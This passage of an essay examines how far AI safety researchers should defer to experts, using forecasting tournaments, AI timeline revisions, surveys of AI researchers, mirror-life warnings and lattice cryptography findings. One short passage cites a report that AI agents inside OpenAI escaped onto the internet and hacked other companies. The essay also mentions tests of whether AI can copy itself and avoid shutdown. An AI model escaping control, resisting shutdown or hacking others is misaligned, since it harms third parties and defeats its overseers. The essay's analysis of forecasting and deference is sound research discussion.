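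The same limit applies to specialists who warn about AI. Szathmáry has warned that evolving AI might replace or dominate humanity. His knowledge of evolution is a good reason to trust him on how self-replicating systems would tend to evolve, but a much weaker reason to believe that companies are about to lose control of them.

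## Who forecast AI progress well: the 2022 tournament and later records

Biologists and economists have no special skill at predicting how fast AI will improve or how AI systems will behave. People who study AI or its dangers might have that skill, and so might superforecasters, who mostly know little about AI but have made unusually accurate forecasts on other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later collected the forecasts about laboratory novices and economic growth, asked both groups the same questions.

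### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute led 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded them for accuracy and for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, as well as people who study threats to humanity in general.

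In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 percent chance that humans would go extinct by then. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another.

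In 2022 the organisers could not reward forecasters for being right about 2100, so they also offered bonuses for predicting what other participants would forecast. The participants who predicted this best gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right, because people with typical opinions can easily guess what others think.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. When the institute asked members of the public to give the odds of extinction as "one in so many" instead of as a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That seems likely, but an effect much smaller than a millionfold could still be far larger than an eightfold gap.

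The format may have made it hard to change anyone's mind. Participants argued mostly in written comments, and one recalled waiting so long for replies, more than a week, that they had forgotten the details by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a more intensive exercise in the spring of 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse without recovery) fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

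Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group pointed to the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. Neither knowing a lot about AI nor having a good record of forecasting elections settles which comparison is right.

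Participants also looked for an event before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. By their own estimates, learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. The study's worked example shows why. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent, and the chance of some informative event at 20 percent, might move to 3.37 percent if it happens and 0.41 percent if it doesn't. The two figures have to average out to the sceptic's present estimate:

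0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0.

Even after the alarming result, this sceptic is far below 20 percent.

Something close to that event has since happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet in 2026 and had begun hacking other companies by July. The sceptics had said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would, so it would be worth asking them again.

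### The first 38 results

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
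| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that result favours the experts' view of AI progress. For the olympiad, the ratio is 3.7 to 1. The ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but they aren't, because faster AI progress would make all four more likely. If an olympiad gold always came with the other three results, the combined ratio would be only 3.7 to 1. The right figure is probably in between, which is still a good reason to prefer AI specialists to superforecasters on how fast AI will improve.

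Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group from the worst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. An outsider would therefore do better to adopt either group's forecast than to guess.

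The experts' lead on AI also looks less impressive beside the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps people who know a technology well tend to expect a lot from it, which helps their score when progress is fast and hurts it when progress is slow. Because all four AI results went the same way, we can't tell from them whether the experts had real insight or just this tendency.

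Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend either. So an outsider who wants to know how AI will do on a test next year should extend the trend line first, then look at a group's median rather than a favourite expert's opinion. This approach doesn't help with forecasting extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

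The best argument for deferring to superforecasters about extinction is that skill at short-range forecasting should carry over to longer ranges. The institute found no support for this argument, since people's accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with their estimates of any long-run risk. So neither worried people nor sceptics can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. But 38 questions, only some of them about AI, may be too few to show who is skilled.

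More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, exists. Domain experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent, though *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' figure for 2050 as 20.5 percent.

### More surprises in 2025 and 2026

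Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd had predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

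AI researchers have badly underestimated AI progress at least once. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, which its AI agents had found. Researchers don't always underestimate progress, though. In an older survey that Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked, six milestones arrived earlier than the experts had predicted and six later, so an outsider can't correct their forecasts by making every date earlier.

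Superforecasters' errors on benchmarks are a strong reason to discount their views on the speed of AI progress, and a weaker one to discount their views on how society will respond. Some people in AI safety go further and conclude that superforecasters' opinions about AI should count for almost nothing. They argue that skill at geopolitics doesn't transfer, and that many superforecasters have never engaged with the arguments for danger. Others reply that the risk also depends on how governments react and how fast businesses adopt AI, and that nobody has a tested record on all of this together. Forecasts about the economy give this reply some support. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and a habit of expecting little change was useful on those questions.

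### Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, reviewed Yudkowsky's past forecasts and argued that people deferred to him too much about AI risk. His clearest examples were old forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI system that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky for being confident, in the 2008 debate with Hanson, that a single project could leap far ahead of the world without much computing power. AI has since improved through many steps at several companies, which have used enormous amounts of computing power.

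Defenders objected that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned what he wrote at about 20, and that the review picked out failures. The first objection is fair for the forecasts of 1999 and 2001 but doesn't apply to the debate with Hanson. The second is also fair, because a list of someone's worst predictions can't show how often they are right. Yudkowsky took AI risk seriously long before most researchers did, and he was right that protein folding was solvable. He also did well in forecasting the olympiad. By early 2022 he had put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 16 percent or more, compared with Christiano's 8 percent. Yudkowsky's figure was at least seven times the superforecasters' and nearly twice the domain experts'.

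Nobody can give Yudkowsky's mixed record an overall score, because many of his predictions had no date or probability. His central claim, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, remains untested because nobody has built one. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore seems right if it means treating Yudkowsky as one well-informed person among several. His record can't support near-certainty about extinction, but it doesn't refute his arguments either.

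### A forecast that changed four times in a year

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has a record that is much easier to check. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75 percent. At those rates, a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 to 18 months. They were grading their own forecast, but Todd also ranks it among the most accurate. It overestimated the pace of progress, whereas nearly all other forecasts underestimated it.

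The group revised its dates repeatedly in 2026. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his dates had moved later. In April, his median date for an AI system that could replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the group's dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

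A much larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

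A good forecaster's revisions should look unpredictable, because anyone who already expects to shorten their dates next month should shorten them today. The AI Futures Project's revisions went in both directions, which fits this standard. The size of the November surprise is more worrying. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied. Surprises that large should be rare, and Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model without reaching a firm answer. If the model's August forecasts were overconfident, its November forecasts may be too.

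METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. When forecasters all change their forecasts because of one report, their agreement isn't independent evidence for its findings. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed with the direction of the changes but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought many people were belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months. An outsider has good reason to take 2027 seriously as a possibility, but not to adopt any one group's date.

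### Who is an expert on AI risk?

People who build AI systems seem to be the obvious experts on whether those systems are dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, two-thirds of them academics. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 percent that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned therefore appears to be weak evidence that someone considers the risks serious or urgent.

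Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because they help with nearly everything. Much of the case for AI risk rests on it. Only 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's summary gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which is a slip.)

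Experts may be more familiar with the argument they seem to reject than this result suggests. 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, so many of them accepted much of the idea without knowing what AI safety researchers call it. People also forget or never learn the names of things they use. For example, 43 percent of these experts reported no real familiarity with the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data and is how much of machine learning works.

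Field suggests that scepticism comes partly from not knowing the research. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Their opinions could also have led them to the research, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field had participants read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

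The survey can't show what AI researchers in general believe, because only about one in ten of those invited replied, and people already interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. The sample included few safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

### People who study what they fear

Almost everyone who becomes an AI safety researcher already believes that AI might be dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments for AI risk and 100 find them convincing. If half of those 100 and 2 percent of the other 900 enter the field, it will have 68 members. Whether the arguments are good or bad, 50 of those members (74 percent) will accept them, compared with only 10 percent of all readers.

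The selection of experts was a problem in the 2022 tournament, where about 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The 2023 study recruited its worried group through referrals from that movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. That group's 20 percent estimate therefore reflects the views of people the organisers chose for being worried, and doesn't show what AI experts in general believe.

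Despite this selection, safety researchers can still be right and respond to evidence. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates during the study, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk. Someone who joined the field out of fear can also report accurately what an AI system did in a test, and outsiders can rely on such reports much more than on the same person's estimate of the chance of extinction.

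Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title by being right about questions that mostly resolved within two years, a period in which little usually changes. This may favor people who expect little change, whether or not they understand why change happens. AI companies, meanwhile, attract people who think AI is worth building.

Recruiting people before finding out what they think could reduce the problem. A commenter on the 2022 tournament suggested inviting university researchers who work on unrelated subjects and are about as busy as the experts were. The commenter predicted that even then, those who agreed to spend months debating existential risk would be unusually open to strange ideas. A better but much more expensive test would be to pay a random sample of AI researchers enough that most accepted.

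## What separates the cases, and a rule for how much to defer

Experts did very well in some of these disputes and badly in others. Nuclear physicists were right that a bomb could not ignite the air. AI researchers expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics around 2054, but it did so in 2026. The table compares the experts' claims. A mechanism claim is about how something works or what obstacles it faces, and a forecast is about what will happen or when. "Quick feedback" means that the experts regularly learned fairly soon whether judgments of that kind were right.

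| What the experts held | Field | Had they considered it? | Quick feedback? | Kind of claim | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C does not treat cancer | Cancer medicine | Not at first | No | Mechanism | Right about pills, unsettled for injections |
| Continents do not move | Geology | Yes | No | Mechanism | Wrong |
| Acid, not bacteria, causes ulcers | Stomach medicine | Hardly | No | Mechanism | Wrong |
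| COVID-19 is not airborne | Infection control | Yes | No | Mechanism | Wrong |
| COVID-19 will kill about 30,000 people in the UK by the end of 2020 | Statistics, epidemiology and others | Yes | No | Forecast | Far too low, but closer than laypeople |
| An atomic bomb cannot ignite the air | Nuclear physics | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | Right |
| Colliders will not destroy the earth | Particle physics | Yes | Partly | Mechanism | Right so far |
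| The Castle Bravo bomb will yield 4 to 8 megatons | Weapons physics | Yes | Yes | Forecast | Too low (15) |
| Protein shapes are predictable | Structural biology | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | Right |
| Nobody will predict them soon | Structural biology | Yes | No | Forecast | Wrong |
| Building with carbon atoms on diamond is extremely hard | Surface physics | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | Right so far |
| Novices fail in the laboratory for lack of practical skill | Biology | Partly | Yes | Mechanism | Right that most fail, less right about why |
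| 40 percent of novices with AI will finish the core tasks | Virology | Yes | No | Forecast | Far too high (5.2 percent) |
| AI will not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030 | Biology and biosecurity | Yes | No | Forecast | Wrong within months |
| Tasks that AI cannot do will limit growth | Economics | Yes | No | Mechanism | Unknown for advanced AI |
| US growth will be about 3.5 percent in the late 2040s even if AI progress is rapid | Economics | Mostly | No | Forecast | Unknown |
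| Smarter agents do not cost much more | Economics | Hardly | No | Mechanism | Unknown |
| Natural selection need not make AI selfish | Evolutionary theory | Yes | Yes, on paper | Mechanism | Right about the theory |
| AI will not solve a major mathematical problem until about 2054 | AI research | Yes | No | Forecast | Wrong (2026) |

Where the outcome is known, experts were at least mostly right about seven of ten mechanism claims but missed on all six forecasts. That comparison is a little unfair to forecasters, since a number is easier to miss than a yes-or-no answer. The British experts also came closer on COVID-19 deaths than laypeople did. But in three of the six misses, the experts underestimated AI.

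Feedback seems to matter even more. Experts were right about all six mechanisms where they had at least some feedback, and right about one in four where they had none. The ulcer doctors had misleading feedback, because acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers for a while and so seemed to confirm the wrong theory.

Several cases break the pattern. Cancer specialists were right about vitamin C pills before they had tested them, probably because most proposed cancer treatments fail. The designers of Castle Bravo had a good theory and earlier tests to learn from, and still got the yield badly wrong. American geologists and infection-control specialists had considered the questions they got wrong. An onlooker could have found European and South African geologists who disagreed with the Americans, and aerosol scientists who disagreed with the infection-control specialists.

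These cases are not a random sample. Some are famous, and the others bear on arguments about AI. Anyone who rates them also knows how they ended, which can bias the ratings, for example towards judging that geologists lacked good feedback. The pattern fits what Kahneman and Klein found about intuition, so it is probably real, but the counts are not probabilities. The best available count is still from medicine, where 13 to 40 percent of the established treatments that researchers retested failed.

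### A rule in six steps

An AI safety researcher whose argument depends on another field could proceed as follows.

1. Split the argument into claims and assign each one to the field that studies it. The dispute over airborne COVID-19, for example, belonged partly to aerosol scientists and partly to epidemiologists. Some claims will belong to no field.

2. Defer strongly on established mechanisms and practical obstacles, and much less on forecasts that depend on what AI will be able to do. Philip Moriarty deserves strong deference on why diamond is so hard to work with, but much less on how long AI would need to build self-copying machines. Defer less if specialists in a neighbouring field disagree, as they did about continental drift.

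3. Check coverage for each claim, using evidence other than the experts' conclusion. The survey in which economists agreed that growth would stay low until 2100 had told them nothing about advanced AI, and agency theorists had hardly ever modelled a principal who reasons less well than the agent.

4. Ask specialists for conditional forecasts, which let them take the AI capability as given and use what they know. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory, but the difference they expected AI to make was close to the trial's best estimate.

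5. Look for the strongest objection before publishing. A chemist could have caught Yudkowsky's slip about "covalently bonded" bacteria in a minute.

6. Report both your personal credence and your all-things-considered credence, so that nobody counts the experts' opinion twice.

### How other proposals compare

Chris Hallquist's *Trusting Expert Consensus* offers an older and simpler rule, the best known of this kind among rationalists. It bases deference on how many experts agree. If the share of experts who dissent is smaller than the few percent of people who will endorse any absurdity in a survey, the consensus should almost always outweigh whatever else a layperson knows. A strong majority is strong evidence, but other evidence can sometimes outweigh it. A bare majority gives an outsider little evidence. The last heuristic is to discount experts whose opinions you could have predicted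 from facts unrelated to whether those opinions are true.

Hallquist illustrates this with two examples. In a survey from 2000, a strong but not overwhelming majority of economists (72.5 percent) mainly agreed that tariffs usually reduce a society's welfare, while 20.1 percent agreed with provisos and 6 percent disagreed. About 73 percent of philosophers are atheists, but about 72 percent of philosophers of religion are theists. The last heuristic favours philosophers as a whole, for much the same reason that Lewis discounted philosophers of religion.

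Hallquist's heuristics take less work than the six steps, and grading by the size of the majority is worth adding to the second step. But they leave out coverage, so under the first heuristic, the economists who had never been told about advanced AI would have settled the question of explosive growth. The heuristics also treat a field's opinion as equally reliable on every question, although the same specialists can be reliable about an obstacle and unreliable about a date.

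Levy and Varley set a harder standard, which they call apt deference. They define deferring as taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously while making up your mind, and dissenting with appropriate caution. This takes a feel for the field that no list of steps can supply. Outsiders have to rely on people who have it, and the fourth and fifth steps are meant to help them do that.

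### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things build their DNA and proteins from only one form of each. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that they were delighted by the idea of building bacteria from the opposite forms. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) reports that the foundation gave a team three million dollars to work towards it.

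John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, later noticed that the meeting had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. Chemists had briefly warned in the 1990s that ordinary life would have no way to attack mirror organisms, but biologists had thought such organisms too remote to worry about. So although everyone at the meeting agreed, their agreement didn't cover safety.

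The worry resurfaced through Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Davidson's work on growth. Accounts differ on who raised it first. According to Ornes, someone on the funder's biosecurity team suggested the subject, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. According to The New York Times (2024), Esvelt took the concern to the funder. He was not an expert in all the fields involved, so in February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, with the same hope. None could reassure him, and all of them found something in the argument that was new to them.

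From late 2023 a larger group tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The immunologist Timothy Hand first raised a good objection, that the body can make antibodies against any shape. He then found a problem at an earlier stage. The cells that first detect an invader use receptors that fit only one of the two forms, so they might never alert the rest of the immune system. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told The New York Times. "And we failed." Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, gave up her work on mirror cells. Glass came to fear that much of his work over 20 years had been leading toward a catastrophe.

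In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), along with a 299-page technical report. UNESCO has since recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for research that leads to a mirror microbe. A scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General issued a brief on the risks in March 2026.

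The most persuasive part of this history is that people changed their minds against their own interests, as Adamala and Glass did when they called for restrictions on the field they had built careers in. But the funder was already worried, the organisers chose whom to consult, and nobody can safely test the danger by releasing a mirror microbe. Some specialists remain unconvinced. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and doesn't want fear of them to stop useful work on mirror proteins. Others point out that sugars called glycans already exist in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

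An outsider who follows the rule would defer strongly to immunologists about which receptors can bind which molecules. The prediction that ecosystems would collapse depends on a much longer chain of inference and deserves less confidence. Estimates of when scientists could create mirror life also deserve less confidence. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it might take ten to 30 years, and faster AI research could shorten that.

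### Anthropic's lattice results

Specialists took years to examine mirror bacteria, but a first answer in cryptography, where a proposed attack can be checked on paper, took two weeks. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers what its unreleased AI models had found about lattices, the mathematical grids behind the main codes designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November it published the results, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists, published its verdict the same day.

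The main result was a new quantum attack on lattices with a repeating structure, which the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use for efficiency. For a fixed number of repeating components of size n, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. That is far slower growth than cryptographers had believed possible, so making the components larger would add much less security than they had thought. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which makes the attack require much more computation.

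CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest version of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have done only about 2¹¹⁸. Older attacks need far fewer operations than the new one, and even those are hopelessly impractical. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for the standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, since they were more likely to cause harm by changing their systems in a hurry.

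The panel made three kinds of statement, and an outsider should treat them differently. The panel says the attack does not break today's standards. This is a calculation about a known mechanism, and nearly everyone should accept it on the panel's word. The panel also thinks it reasonable to expect that someone will soon improve the attack, which is a forecast that depends partly on AI. The panel leaves open whether an improved attack would threaten real systems, which it calls a key question.

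Cryptographers did not fully agree beforehand. In June, *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, had disputed another cryptographer's reassurance that no known attack benefited from the repeating structure at the sizes in use. The reassurance is still true as worded, but it is less comforting now that an attack exploits the structure at larger sizes. The panel recommends combining codes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break them all.

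Consultation stops working when findings are kept secret, as some were that same week. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, and that they would not publish their methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy, and complains that people were confusing the secret findings with the published ones. NIST seems to have been expressing confidence about the published ones.

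Outsiders can't check coverage or look for objections when they don't know what the claim is. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording of the government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of codes, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is a skilled guess. But everyone who has seen the findings recommends moving to the new standards faster, and cryptographers already recommended the move, so an organisation can follow the advice without knowing whether the guess is right.

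### Will amateurs be able to make a virus by 2028?

AI safety researchers warn that AI will soon give amateurs the skill to make dangerous viruses. A testable version of this warning is that by the end of 2028, at least a quarter of novices like those in Active Site's trial could complete all three core tasks with AI's help. In 2025, 5.2 percent did. The probabilities below are invented, but the evidence is real.

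The claim splits into two premises. First, AI will give nearly every novice a sound plan. Second, at least a quarter of novices with a sound plan will get through the laboratory work. Suppose a researcher thinks the first premise is 90 percent likely, and the second 70 percent likely if the first is true. Their personal credence in the whole claim is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent.

The first premise is a forecast about AI. Biologists have a poor record on such forecasts, and the 2026 models have stopped making several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the researcher can leave it at 90. The second premise is about a practical obstacle, so the views of people who work in laboratories should count for a lot.

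The trial's data don't show whether the second premise is true. Of the participants with AI, 69 percent grew cells, and 41 percent of those with a workable plan for assembling DNA succeeded at it. Suppose a sound plan also raised success at producing the virus to 41 percent. If the three tasks were independent, 0.69 × 0.41 × 0.41, or 12 percent, would complete all three. If the same people tended to succeed at all of them, the figure could be as high as 41 percent, so a quarter is within the possible range.

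Have specialists considered it? After seeing the results, the trial's forecasters predicted that 11 percent of novices with AI would finish in 2030, which suggests they would reject the second premise. But they answered before anyone had shown how much of the failure came from bad plans. Say there is an even chance that their forecast covers the premise. Say also that forecasters who had considered it would reject it 20 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false, and that the others would reject it half the time either way. The odds on the second premise become

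(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.35 ÷ 0.65) = 1.26,

or 56 percent, and the whole claim falls to 50 percent.

The researcher can do better by asking laboratory biologists a conditional question: if every novice had a sound plan, would a quarter of them finish? Suppose most say no. Virologists overestimated novices in 2025, so a "no" from people like them would be especially telling. With the same 20 and 80 percent, but no doubt about coverage, the odds are

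(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 0.58,

or 37 percent. The whole claim is now at 33 percent. (To avoid double counting, this answer replaces the older forecast.)

The biologists' strongest objection is probably that people who recognised a good plan were also more careful in the lab, so the 41 percent is too high for everyone else. If the researcher finds this convincing and lowers their figure for the second premise to 60 percent, their personal credence falls to 54 percent. But their all-things-considered credence should stay at about 33 percent, because the biologists presumably had this objection in mind when they said no.

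So the researcher reports both 54 percent and 33 percent. Decisions should be based on the second figure, and a one in three chance is enough to justify preparing. That figure doesn't account for how many amateurs would want to make a virus or could get the materials, which are questions for other specialists.

### Two objections

A critic could say that such a rule excuses any disagreement. Hallquist's last heuristic has already been used this way. Hallquist thinks non-experts should assume that Jesus probably existed, partly because an estimated three-quarters or more of non-religious biblical scholars think so. Godfrey (2013), in *When trusting the expert consensus is wrong*, used the heuristic to reject this conclusion, arguing that biblical scholars' opinions are predictable from things unrelated to the truth. The coverage check can be used similarly, because someone who dislikes what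 economists say can always add a detail to the question and claim that economists have never considered it.

No wording can prevent this, and Levy would add that an outsider needs some expertise to apply any of the steps well. But an expert's oversight is a reason to doubt only the conclusions it affects. Moriarty's team had not considered superintelligence, which is a reason to doubt his timescale but not the difficulty of placing carbon atoms. Before they hear the answer, researchers can write down whom they will ask and what would count as having considered the question. They can also apply the check to experts who agree with them. A researcher who finds that every specialist who disagreed had overlooked the question, and that none who agreed had, is using the check to protect a conclusion.

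The other objection, that specialists have neither the time nor the interest, is partly right. Very few of the economists and AI experts invited to forecast growth finished the survey, and those who did may be unusual. Specialists considered the concerns about mirror bacteria because a wealthy funder paid for years of work and a well-connected microbiologist contacted them.

Most researchers need much less than that. They only need to ask an immunologist whether a certain receptor can bind a certain molecule, not whether the world will end. Paying 20 biologists $500 each to answer one conditional question and criticise a draft would cost $10,000, about half a percent of what the Active Site trial cost. Many answers are already in print. If nobody replies, that indicates neither agreement nor objection. The researcher can still publish a personal credence and name the premise that no specialist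 has checked, so that an interested biologist knows where to start.
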